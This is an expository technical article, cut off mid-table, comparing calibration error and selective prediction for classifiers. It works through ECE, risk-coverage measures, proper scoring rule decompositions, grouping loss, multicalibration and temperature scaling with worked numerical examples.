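# Calibration error and selective prediction: whether optimising a classifier for one harms the other

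## What calibration error and selective prediction measure

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It may label a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object, or a scan as healthy or diseased. Most classifiers also give each prediction a confidence score, a number that indicates how likely the prediction is to be right.

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct at that confidence. Selective prediction, which many papers call selective classification, means answering only for inputs where the confidence exceeds a threshold and rejecting the rest, often by handing them to a person. A confidence score works well for selective prediction if the rejected inputs are mostly ones the classifier would have got wrong.

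The reject option dates from 1957, when C. K. Chow studied character-recognition systems that could decline to decide. Calibration became a large research topic in deep learning after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, that recent networks were far more confident than they were accurate. Many methods now exist for correcting this overconfidence, but their effect on selective prediction is disputed. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions.

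### From logits to a confidence score

A neural network that chooses among K classes first computes K raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest of these numbers. That number, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the usual confidence score.

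The softmax output has the form of a probability, but the formula does not ensure that predictions with an MSP of 0.67 are correct 67% of the time. Some other confidence scores do not have that form. A score can come directly from the logits, from several runs of the same network, or from a second model trained to detect the first model's mistakes. Any real-valued score can be used to decide which predictions to reject, but a score must lie between 0 and 1 to be calibrated.

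### Calibration error

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows. Let Ŷ be the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Then for every p between 0 and 1,

Pr(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p

If a classifier is calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be correct. This definition applies to groups of predictions that share a confidence value, not to individual predictions.

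No finite test set allows a direct check, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. The standard remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width and to compare average confidence with accuracy inside each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, acc(m) is the share of the bin's predictions that are correct, and conf(m) is their mean confidence. A lower calibration error is better, and 0 means that no bin has a gap between accuracy and mean confidence. The result depends on the chosen number of bins (15 is common), because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

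### Risk, coverage and ranking

A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a rule that accepts an input only when the classifier's confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is meant to lower selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

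*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) includes such a curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with MSP as the score. The network was wrong on about 29% of the test images when it answered all of them. When it answered only the more confident half, it was wrong on about 6% of that half.

In practice, users often fix the risk they will tolerate and then measure the remaining coverage. Another option is to set the threshold by weighing the harm of an error against the harm of a rejection. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built a procedure that uses labelled data to select a threshold that keeps the true error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. They set the limit at 1% for a network with about 6.5% error on CIFAR-10, the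 ten-class version of the same benchmark. The network then classified 79% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.9%.

Their paper also points out that a score for selective prediction only needs to rank the inputs. Once the user has chosen a coverage, say 79%, the classifier answers the 79% of inputs with the highest scores, so which inputs it answers depends only on the order of the scores.

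For comparisons between methods, researchers usually reduce the curve to a single number. The commonest is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the average of the selective risk over all coverages. Lower is better. A classifier that makes many mistakes has a high AURC even with an ideal ranking, since at full coverage it must answer everything. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the part that no ranking could avoid. An ideal ranking puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. If the overall error rate is r, the selective risk is then zero up to a coverage of 1 − r, and at any higher coverage c it is (c − (1 − r)) / c. The area under that ideal curve is approximately

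r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

The excess AURC (E-AURC) is the AURC minus the AURC of an ideal ranking at the same error rate, so an ideal ranking gets 0. On CIFAR-100, the ideal ranking's AURC was 0.048 and the E-AURC of the MSP was 0.051, so close to half of the MSP's AURC came from the network's error rate and the rest from imperfect ranking.

A different summary ignores coverage. Take one correct and one wrong prediction at random: the AUROC, as this literature uses it, is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for an ideal ranking and 0.5 for a score that carries no information about errors. (The same abbreviation also has an older use, for how well a classifier separates two classes.)

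AUROC and AURC can rank two confidence scores differently, even for the same classifier, because they weight misplaced errors differently. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC equals the error rate with each error weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with equal or lower confidence. An error at the 10th percentile of confidence has a weight of about 0.1, one at the median 0.7, and one at the 90th percentile 2.3. A few very confident mistakes can therefore raise AURC a good deal while hardly changing AUROC.

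### Why calibration looks like a help

Guo and colleagues introduced their work on calibration with an example of rejection, in which an automated diagnosis system should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated and answers only when its confidence is above 0.9, at least 90% of its answers must be right. An overconfident classifier can fall below that accuracy, and its most confident mistakes are the ones that pass the threshold. Reducing overconfidence ought to make it reject more of them.

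Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, dispute what they call the common wisdom that better calibration should improve failure prediction. Failure prediction means telling a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones, and is usually measured by AURC and AUROC. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) also starts from the premise that better calibration should improve selective classification, but reports that a large cut in ECE did not improve it. The expectation persists, and *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a result consistent with it. In models that diagnose 25 clinical conditions, higher calibration error on the positive cases went with worse selective performance.

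The argument from the 0.9 threshold is sound, but it only addresses where a user should set the threshold. It doesn't establish how many inputs will pass or whether another score would have let through fewer errors at the same coverage, both of which depend on the ranking.

### Two models, scored on every measure

*What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives an example that clearly distinguishes the measures. Two models predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95, including the wrong ones. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

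| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% | A |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | about 0.23 | A |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | about 0.049 | 0 | B |
| Coverage at accuracy above 95% | 0 | 0.40 | B |

Model A's ECE is 0 because all its predictions fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. Model B's predictions fall in two bins, with 40% at confidence 0.6, all correct, and 60% at confidence 0.4, all wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4 in each bin, so the weighted average is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.40. This result depends on the choice of bins. A single wide bin would give Model B an ECE of only 0.08, the difference between its mean confidence of 0.48 and its accuracy of 0.40.

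The order reverses for ranking, where Model B does better. Model A gives correct and wrong predictions the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, while Model B scores every correct prediction above every wrong one. An investor who acts only on Model B's predictions at 0.6 never trades on a wrong prediction, but gives up 60% of the opportunities. A threshold on Model A's scores accepts either every prediction or none, so every trade carries a 5% risk of a wrong prediction.

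Model A's coverage can only be lowered by rejecting predictions at random, which doesn't change the error rate. Its risk-coverage curve is therefore flat at 0.05, and its AURC is also 0.05. An ideal ranking at the same accuracy would have an AURC of 0.05 + 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.0013, so Model A's E-AURC is about 0.049. Model B already has the ideal ranking, so its AURC is the minimum for its accuracy, 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.233, and its E-AURC is 0.

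Galil and colleagues report an AURC of 0.12 for Model B, which does not match the formula. Software can also return other values, because the formula assumes that no two inputs share a score and Model B has only two distinct scores. The value 0.233 assumes a random order within each tied group. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that draws straight lines between the distinct thresholds, which would give 0.18. All three values are well above Model A's 0.05.

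So AURC, a measure designed for selective prediction, favours Model A, which has no ability to rank its errors, over Model B, which ranks them perfectly. This happens because AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, and Model A is far more accurate. Log loss and the Brier score, which assess the stated probabilities as a whole, also favour Model A. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and the Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome. Lower is better for both. Galil and colleagues compute a log loss of 0.23 for Model A against 0.93 for Model B, and a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.54.

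Researchers disagree about whether AURC's mixing of accuracy with the quality of the confidence score is a defect. Galil and colleagues think it is, because AURC may improve through better accuracy alone, with no improvement in the confidence score. E-AURC removes only part of the problem. Galil and colleagues compare two models that each give every prediction the same confidence and so rank predictions equally badly. The model with 20% accuracy gets an E-AURC of about 0.32, and the one with 80% accuracy gets about 0.18.

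Jaeger and colleagues defend AURC on exactly this point. Many methods for improving confidence also alter how the classifier trains, and with that the mistakes it makes. A method that damages accuracy may add mistakes that are easy to detect, and then its AUROC goes up although users are worse off. AURC charges the method for the extra mistakes. The objection is a strong one wherever training changes. When a method only rescales the scores of a finished classifier and leaves its predictions alone, accuracy is constant and the dispute has no practical effect: AURC and E-AURC then differ by a fixed amount. (Newer area measures weight the errors differently again.)

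In this example, Model A is still the better model for some purposes. An investor who accepts a 5% error rate can act on all of Model A's predictions but only 40% of Model B's. Galil and colleagues add that AUROC and selective risk are of no use for a weather forecast that must go out every day. The forecaster has to state a probability each time and cannot abstain.

### Three meanings of "conflict"

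A claim that calibration and selective prediction conflict may be a claim about the best achievable solutions. On this reading, the classifier with the lowest possible calibration error and the classifier with the best possible ranking are different classifiers, and reaching one optimum means giving up the other. Model A is no evidence for that. It proves something weaker, that perfect calibration is compatible with a useless ranking. Model B points the other way, because its calibration is easy to repair. Replace every 0.6 with 1 and every 0.4 with 0, and the ECE drops from 0.40 to 0 while the AUROC stays at 1. (A confidence of 0 cannot be a maximum softmax probability, which is at least one third with three classes, but a separate confidence score can take that value.)

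The claim may instead be that a method that lowers a classifier's ECE also raises its AURC or lowers its AUROC. Zhu and colleagues mean this when they write that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for failure prediction. A method can have this side effect even if some classifier is ideal in both respects, because a particular training loss or rescaling may not produce that classifier. Testing for the effect requires comparing the same classifier, or the same training recipe, with and without the method.

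The claim may instead be about choosing among finished models, where ECE favours one and AUROC another. Galil and colleagues report that, in a large set of image classifiers, the best model by AUROC was not always the best calibrated. The two metrics also favour different models when comparing Models A and B, but neither model was derived from the other, and Model A's ranking was not damaged by calibration.

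## What theory says about the two goals

A single score can provably be ideal for both calibration and ranking. But some changes that improve a score's calibration ruin its ranking, and these changes can be identified mathematically.

### Changing the numbers but not the order

Let s(x) be the confidence score for an input x, and let φ be any strictly increasing function, which preserves the order of the scores. A selective classifier with threshold t accepts x when s(x) ≥ t, which is true exactly when φ(s(x)) ≥ φ(t). Replacing the scores s(x) with φ(s(x)) and the threshold t with φ(t) therefore leaves the set of accepted inputs unchanged. Selective risk stays the same at every coverage, and so do AURC, E-AURC and AUROC.

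Rescaling a classifier's confidence scores can change its ECE greatly without affecting which inputs it answers at a given coverage. Suppose a classifier is right 75% of the time and gives each input a score s between 0 and 1. Replacing every s by 0.99 + 0.01s puts all confidences between 0.99 and 1, so the ECE is between 0.24 and 0.25. If every s is replaced by 0.01s instead, the ECE is between 0.74 and 0.75.

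So a score's ranking does not determine its ECE, and Model A's constant confidence of 0.95 showed that the ECE does not determine the ranking either. Weather forecasters have long known this. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the long-run frequency of rain is always a reliable forecast, though not an informative one.

The proof needs φ to be strictly increasing. A function with flat stretches gives the same value to inputs that used to have different scores, so their order is lost. Isotonic regression, a common calibration method, fits a step function, and histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. Both methods leave the accepted set identical only when the threshold falls between two steps. Rabanser and Papernot write that the set stays identical, but a few paragraphs later they warn that histogram binning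 destroys the order within each bin. Temperature scaling falls outside the proof for another reason. With three or more classes, the new maximum softmax probability depends on all the logits and not just on the old maximum probability, so the order of inputs can change.

### A score that is ideal for both

Write h(x) for the predicted class and η_h(x) for the true probability that this prediction is right, given everything in the input:

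η_h(x) = Pr(h(x) = Y | X = x)

If a classifier could use η_h itself as its confidence score, it would be perfectly calibrated, because on average 80% of its predictions on inputs with η_h = 0.8 would be right.

A confidence score equal to η_h, the probability that the classifier h is correct on a given input, would also give the best possible ranking. The accuracy on any accepted set is the average of η_h over that set. Replacing accepted inputs with an equal share of rejected ones that have a higher η_h therefore raises accuracy without changing coverage. So the best set at coverage c is the share c of inputs with the highest η_h, which a threshold on η_h selects. This holds at every coverage, so no score computed from the input can have a lower AURC for the same classifier.

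Apart from the order of ties, η_h is also the only score that is perfect for both calibration and selective prediction. If a score orders inputs exactly as η_h does, inputs with the same score have the same chance of being classified correctly. Calibration then requires the score to equal that chance, which is η_h.

In practice nobody knows η_h, and a real score can fail in either respect. Suppose a classifier is 90% likely to be right on half its inputs and 60% likely to be right on the other, so its accuracy is 75%. Three sets of confidence scores for it compare as follows.

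| Stated confidence | ECE | Risk at half coverage | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 for every input | 0 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| 0.99 for the easier half, 0.8 for the harder | 0.145 | 10% | 0.7 | about 0.189 |
| 0.9 for the easier half, 0.6 for the harder | 0 | 10% | 0.7 | 0.165 |

If a classifier is right on 90% of the easier half of its inputs and 60% of the harder half, stating 0.75 confidence for every input matches its overall accuracy, but a user who wants to answer only half the inputs has to choose them at random. If it states 0.99 for the easier half and 0.8 for the harder half, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.09 and 0.2, an average gap of 0.145. The user can now select the easier half, though, where the classifier is wrong only 10% of the time. Stating 0.9 and 0.6 keeps the same ranking and closes both gaps.

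The Brier score in this table is the average of (s − z)², where z is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.99 and 0.8, and a developer wants to lower its ECE. Changing the scores to 0.9 and 0.6 brings the ECE to 0 and leaves the risk at half coverage at 10%. Changing every score to 0.75 also brings the ECE to 0, but raises that risk to 25%. The ECE is the same after either change, so a calibration method can lower it and still harm selective prediction, even though the two goals are compatible.

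### Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or log loss, does distinguish them, because it depends on more than calibration. To see what else it contains, let C be the share of predictions that are right among those with score s. Then s − z = (s − C) + (C − z). Squaring this produces the cross term 2(s − C)(C − z). Among inputs with the same score, s − C is a constant and C − z averages to zero, so the cross term disappears and

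E[(s − z)²] = E[(s − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)]

Here E denotes an average over inputs and outcomes. The average of (s − C)² is the calibration loss, which resembles the ECE but squares the gaps. The remainder, the refinement loss, is what is left after perfect recalibration. It is low when the score separates inputs into groups whose accuracy is close to 0 or 1.

The same argument works for every proper scoring rule. Let L(p, q) be the expected loss from stating the class probabilities p when the true ones are q. The rule is proper if the excess d(p, q) = L(p, q) − L(q, q) is never negative, so that nobody can gain by stating anything other than the truth. If π denotes the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive the forecast p, the expected loss is

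E[L(p, π)] = E[d(p, π)] + E[L(π, π)]

For log loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and L(π, π) is the entropy of π.

Bröcker derives this for any finite number of classes and also splits the refinement loss into an uncertainty term minus a resolution term. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequencies of the outcomes, and resolution measures how far the frequencies in the separate groups lie from the overall ones. In the example the uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. A constant confidence of 0.75 has a resolution of zero. Scores that separate the halves have a resolution of 0.15² = 0.0225, which lowers the refinement loss to 0.165. If those scores are 0.99 and 0.8, however, the calibration loss is 0.024, which makes the Brier score slightly worse than the constant's. The log loss is also worse, at 0.62 against 0.56. A developer who chose between the two by either proper scoring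 rule would therefore pick the constant confidence, which is useless for rejection.

Refinement is closely related to ranking, but it depends only on how the score groups the inputs, not on the confidence values assigned to the groups. Suppose the values are swapped, so that the easier half gets 0.6 and the harder half gets 0.9. The refinement loss is still 0.165, but a user who answers only the half with the higher stated confidence now gets the harder inputs and a risk of 40%. The swap also raises the calibration loss to 0.09 and the ECE to 0.3.

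Perfect calibration therefore guarantees that a score never ranks a less accurate group of inputs above a more accurate one, though the score may fail to separate the two groups.

Exact recalibration, which replaces each score s with C, the true accuracy at that score, therefore never harms selective prediction. A threshold on C gives the lowest selective risk at every coverage among all rejection rules that use only s, by the same swapping argument used for η_h. Recalibration leaves the accepted sets unchanged if accuracy already rises with s everywhere, and corrects the order wherever accuracy falls as s rises. Bröcker proves the counterpart for losses, that the recalibrated version of a forecast has the best expected score among all forecasts derived from that forecast.

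Calibration methods that harm selective prediction must depart from this ideal. Some merge scores that have different accuracies, as histogram binning does when its bins are wide. Others estimate C from too little data, or retrain the classifier, which changes its predictions as well as its scores.

### Grouping loss

Refinement loss mixes what a better score could still remove with what nobody can remove. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, separate the two. Let Q be the true probability given the whole input, which for a correctness score is η_h. The refinement loss in the Brier score is then

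E[C(1 − C)] = E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The average of (C − Q)² is the grouping loss, which arises when inputs with different true probabilities share a score. The average of Q(1 − Q) is the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness in the labels that remains even when the input is known.

| Stated confidence | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 for every input | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 |
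| 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.165 |

The Brier scores 0.1875 and 0.189 are almost equal, but they result from different faults. Rescaling can correct the confidences 0.99 and 0.8, but it can't fix the constant 0.75, because easier and harder inputs all get the same value.

Kull and Flach illustrate this with eight inputs that have two features each. The true probability of the positive class depends only on the second feature, but both of their models use only the first. One model outputs 0.9 for four of the inputs and 0.3 for the rest, and the other outputs 0.9 and 0.4 for the same two groups. The true shares of positives in these groups are 0.75 and 0.5. Recalibration makes the models identical and lowers their Brier scores, which here sum over both classes, from 0.5 and 0.47 to 0.438. Of that, 0.375 is irreducible, and a model would have to use the second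 feature to remove the other 0.0625.

Grouping loss in real networks is hard to measure because Q is unknown. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) devised a way to estimate a lower bound. They sort inputs into bins of similar confidence, then use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions based on the features in the network's next-to-last layer. If accuracy differs between regions by more than chance would explain, inputs with the same confidence must differ in their true probability of being classified correctly. The estimate corrects for sampling noise and the width of the confidence bins.

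Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated grouping loss in 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Isotonic recalibration removed the calibration loss but left the grouping loss unchanged. One recalibrated network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was strongly overconfident in one region of its feature space and underconfident in another, and these errors cancelled out on average. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the researchers found little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics it had not seen in training but none on familiar ones.

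This suggests that recalibration leaves the most error uncorrected when the inputs are unlike the training data. The results on familiar data are weaker evidence, because even with a lower bound near zero, dividing the inputs more finely could have revealed more error.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

Grouping loss measures a score's shortfall in Brier score or log loss. Rabanser and Papernot instead decompose the shortfall in accuracy at a chosen coverage. They measure this shortfall against a "perfect ordering", their term for the ideal ranking in the definition of E-AURC. The gap Δ(c) is the perfect ordering's accuracy at coverage c minus the actual accuracy on the accepted inputs, so integrating the gap over all coverages gives the E-AURC.

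Their theorem is for two classes, 0 and 1. Let η(x) be the true probability of class 1, A_c the accepted set at coverage c, and A*_c the set of the same size with the highest η_h. The theorem states that

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes(c) + ε_approx(c) + ε_rank(c)

with these terms:

- Bayes noise, ε_Bayes(c) = E[1 − max(η, 1 − η) | A_c], is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs.
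- Approximation error, ε_approx(c) = E[|η_h − η| | A_c], is meant to capture how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one.
- Ranking error, ε_rank(c) = E[η_h | A*_c] − E[η_h | A_c], is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs.

When the gap is measured on n test inputs, the bound includes an added statistical term, ε_stat = K√(log(1/δ)/n), where K is a constant, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A further term, ε_misc = ε_opt + ε_shift, accounts for imperfect conditions in practice. ε_opt is the final training loss minus the lowest attainable loss. ε_shift is at most the largest difference, over all functions in the model's class, between a function's average on the training data and its average on the test data.

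A strictly increasing map of the confidence score changes neither ε_rank nor ε_approx. Rabanser and Papernot agree about ε_rank but conclude that monotone calibration reduces ε_approx, which does not follow from their own definition. They define ε_approx in terms of the true probabilities, the predicted classes and the accepted set, and the map changes none of these. It can reduce the calibration loss, but that loss is not part of the gap. Recalibration can change ε_approx if it moves some class probabilities across 0.5, because this changes the predicted classes.

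A more serious problem is that ε_approx is defined so that it is zero wherever the classifier predicts class 1, however bad the prediction, because η_h and η are equal there. Suppose η is 0.2 for every input and the classifier always predicts class 1. Its accuracy is 0.2. At a coverage of 0.2, a perfect ordering would give an accuracy of 1, so the gap is 0.8. But ε_approx is 0, ε_rank is 0 because all inputs are equally likely to be right, and ε_Bayes is 0.2. The theorem would then imply 0.8 ≤ 0.2, so it is false as stated.

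A small change repairs it. The approximation error becomes the average of max(η, 1 − η) − η_h, which is the accuracy lost by not predicting the likelier class, and both this average and the one for Bayes noise are taken over A*_c instead of A_c. The two terms then add up to 1 − E[η_h | A*_c], the error rate on the best set of that size. Adding ε_rank gives the error rate on the accepted set, which is never smaller than the gap. In the counterexample the terms become 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which sum to exactly 0.8.

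The repaired version supports Rabanser and Papernot's main conclusion more strongly than the original. The set A*_c does not depend on the confidence score, so ε_rank is the only one of the three terms that a new score for the same classifier can change. In the example with the easier and harder halves, the constant score has a gap of 0.25 at half coverage, with 0.10 from noise and 0.15 from ranking. The other two scores have a gap of 0.10, all from noise.

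### Multicalibration and predicting one's own loss

Ordinary calibration allows errors to cancel between groups of inputs that share a score. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that rules this out for a chosen collection of groups. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, define it through test functions c, which give each input a weight between −1 and 1. For a predictor p of a yes-or-no outcome y, the multicalibration error is the largest value of

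|E[(y − p) · c]|

over all test functions in the collection. If the tests can depend only on p, this is ordinary calibration. Tests that can also use the input, or a network's internal features, give stronger versions.

The constant confidence of 0.75 passes every test that depends only on the score. It clearly fails a test with weight 1 on the easier half and −1 on the harder half, which gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.15.

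Gollakota and colleagues relate this to the practical question of whether a second model can predict the first model's loss better than the first model can. Any predictor implies an estimate of its own loss. If the predicted probability p were the true probability, the expected squared loss would be p(1 − p). They call this estimate the self-entropy predictor. The advantage of another loss predictor f is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the self-entropy predictor.

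The link comes from an identity. For squared loss,

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The left side is the error in the predictor's estimate of its own loss, and the right side is the predictor's ordinary error multiplied by a known number. Anyone who can forecast the left side from the input can also forecast the right side, and has therefore found inputs on which p is systematically too high or too low.

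Expanding the squares makes this precise. If f has advantage α, then the multicalibration error for the test function (f − p(1 − p))(1 − 2p) is at least α/2. Conversely, if the error for a test function of this form is β, which may be negative, then adding β(f − p(1 − p)) to the self-entropy predictor produces a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². The theorem extends to every bounded proper loss, with the slope of its entropy function in place of 1 − 2p.

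When the classifier gives every input a score of 0.75, the self-entropy predictor estimates an expected loss of 0.1875 for each one. The true expected losses are 0.1125 on the easier half and 0.2625 on the harder half. A loss predictor that distinguishes the two halves therefore has an advantage of 0.075², or about 0.0056. It would have no advantage if the classifier scored the easier half 0.9 and the harder half 0.6.

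The squared loss is the same for both outcomes only at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. The self-entropy predictor is therefore exactly right there even if p is badly miscalibrated. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several proper losses that fail to reveal miscalibration at different values of p.

They tested the correspondence on two tables of bank data, one on credit-card defaults and one on a marketing campaign. For several kinds of base model, they measured the worst calibration error among 13 or 15 subgroups of customers and trained four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictors' advantage rose with this calibration error. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, a neural loss predictor had almost no advantage, even within subgroups.

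Rabanser and Papernot apply the theorem to selective prediction. They argue that ε_rank(c) is at most √(2 · Adv), where Adv is the largest advantage of any loss predictor in a chosen class. Their proof loses a factor of 1/c on the way. A direct argument gives the correct dependence on coverage. Let z be 1 for a right prediction, and let δ be 1 on inputs that belong to A*_c but not to A_c, −1 on inputs that belong to A_c but not to A*_c, and 0 elsewhere. Then

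c · ε_rank(c) = E[zδ] = E[(z − s)δ] + E[sδ]

The last term cannot be positive, because A_c already contains the inputs with the highest scores. So if δ is one of the test functions, ε_rank(c) is at most the multicalibration error divided by c. At 10% coverage, the ranking error can be as high as 0.1 when the multicalibration error is 0.01.

Because the function δ depends on the true probabilities, a weak collection of tests or a weak loss predictor may fail to detect a poor ranking. A multicalibrated score also comes close only to the best ranking that the input allows, which still falls short of a perfect ordering because of Bayes noise.

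An experiment by Rabanser and Papernot broadly fits this account. They trained image classifiers, then trained a small network on held-out data to predict from a classifier's internal features whether it would be wrong. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, the small network's advantage over maximum softmax probability grew considerably during training, and temperature scaling did not prevent this. With deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, the advantage stayed near its starting value. However, Rabanser and Papernot plot only the change in advantage since the first training epoch, so a flat line does not show that the advantage is zero.

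### If a score could separate right from wrong

Multicalibration, a strong form of calibration, leads to good ranking. Conversely, *Meta-Cal* (Ma and Blaschko, 2021) derives low calibration error from perfect ranking. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) restates this result as a proposition about selective prediction and builds a training loss on it. Suppose a score g is above a threshold for every right prediction and below it for every wrong one. A new classifier gives the predicted class a probability of 1 when g is above the threshold, and gives each of the k classes a probability of 1/k when g is below it. By the proposition, the new classifier's binned ECE, taken over the worst choice of bins, is no higher than the original's.

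Above the threshold the confidence is 1 and every prediction is right, so there is no gap between confidence and accuracy. Below it all classes are tied, and the result depends on how the classifier breaks the tie. If it picks a class at random, it is right with probability 1/k, which matches its confidence, and the ECE is 0. If it keeps its original prediction, which is wrong, the gap is 1/k. With ten classes and an accuracy of 75%, the ECE is then 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. If the original classifier had a confidence of 0.75 on every input, its ECE was 0, and the inequality fails.

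The larger limitation is the assumption of a perfect separator. Such a separator can exist only if the input determines whether a prediction is right, which label noise prevents. In the example with two halves, no function of the input can pick out the 10% of errors in the easier half. A perfect separator would also already solve selective prediction. *Meta-Cal* itself uses an imperfect separator, a ranking model with a threshold that controls one of its two error rates, but Ma and Blaschko give no such guarantee for the other.

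Low ECE does not require separation either. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the proposition that minimising calibration error requires lowering confidence in wrong predictions and raising it in right ones. The constant confidence of 0.75 is a counterexample, since it does neither and has an ECE of 0.

With an imperfect separator, the same construction can lower accuracy unnecessarily and still leave some calibration error. Suppose there are ten classes, and the threshold separates the easier half of the inputs, where the original classifier is right 90% of the time, from the harder half, where it is right 60% of the time. The new classifier keeps the original predictions on the easier half with a confidence of 1, and guesses at random on the harder half with a confidence of 0.1. Its ECE is 0.05, but its accuracy is 50%, down from 75%. Assigning confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 to the original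 predictions would have brought the ECE to 0 without changing the accuracy.

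## Experiments that rescale the confidence of a trained model

A post-hoc method changes the confidence scores of a trained network, using only labelled data that the network did not train on. Most of these methods don't change the predicted classes, so they can change AURC only by changing how the scores rank the examples.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for calibrating neural networks, corrects the confidence with a single number T. It takes three steps:

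1. Set aside a labelled sample and compute the network's logits for every example in it.
2. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss on this sample when all logits are divided by T.
3. Divide the logits of every new input by the same T before applying the softmax.

If y_i is the true class of example i, the second step minimises

−(1/n) Σ_i log( exp(z_{i,y_i}/T) / Σ_j exp(z_{i,j}/T) )

A temperature T above 1 lowers the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of every input, and a T below 1 raises it. Neither changes which logit is largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same.

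Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, often removes most of the calibration error. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints results for five networks on CIFAR-100. Their ECE was between 4.9% and 16.5% before temperature scaling and between 1.0% and 2.3% afterwards.

The textbook describes T as the value with the lowest ECE on held-out data, but the original method chooses T to minimise log loss, which can give a different value. Galil and colleagues applied temperature scaling to 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that it raised the ECE of some of them.

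Choosing the temperature T that minimises log loss can raise a classifier's expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a two-class classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on 99% of its inputs and is right on 80% of those. On the remaining 1%, its two logits differ by 10, which gives a confidence of 0.99995, but it is right only half the time. Its ECE is 0.005. Each error on that 1% has a log loss of about 10, so the average log loss is lowest at a T of about 1.18. At that temperature, the confidence on most inputs drops from 0.80 to 0.76, and the ECE rises to 0.041.

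### When a new temperature changes the ranking

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the largest term gives the MSP at temperature T as

MSP_T = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−(z_top − z_j)/T))

where the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one. With two classes the sum has a single term, which depends only on the gap between the two logits. A larger gap means a higher MSP at every T, so temperature scaling cannot reorder the inputs. AURC and AUROC stay exactly the same.

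With three or more classes, the order can change. Compare an input with logits (2, 0, 0) and an input with logits (2, 0.6, −10):

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.965 |
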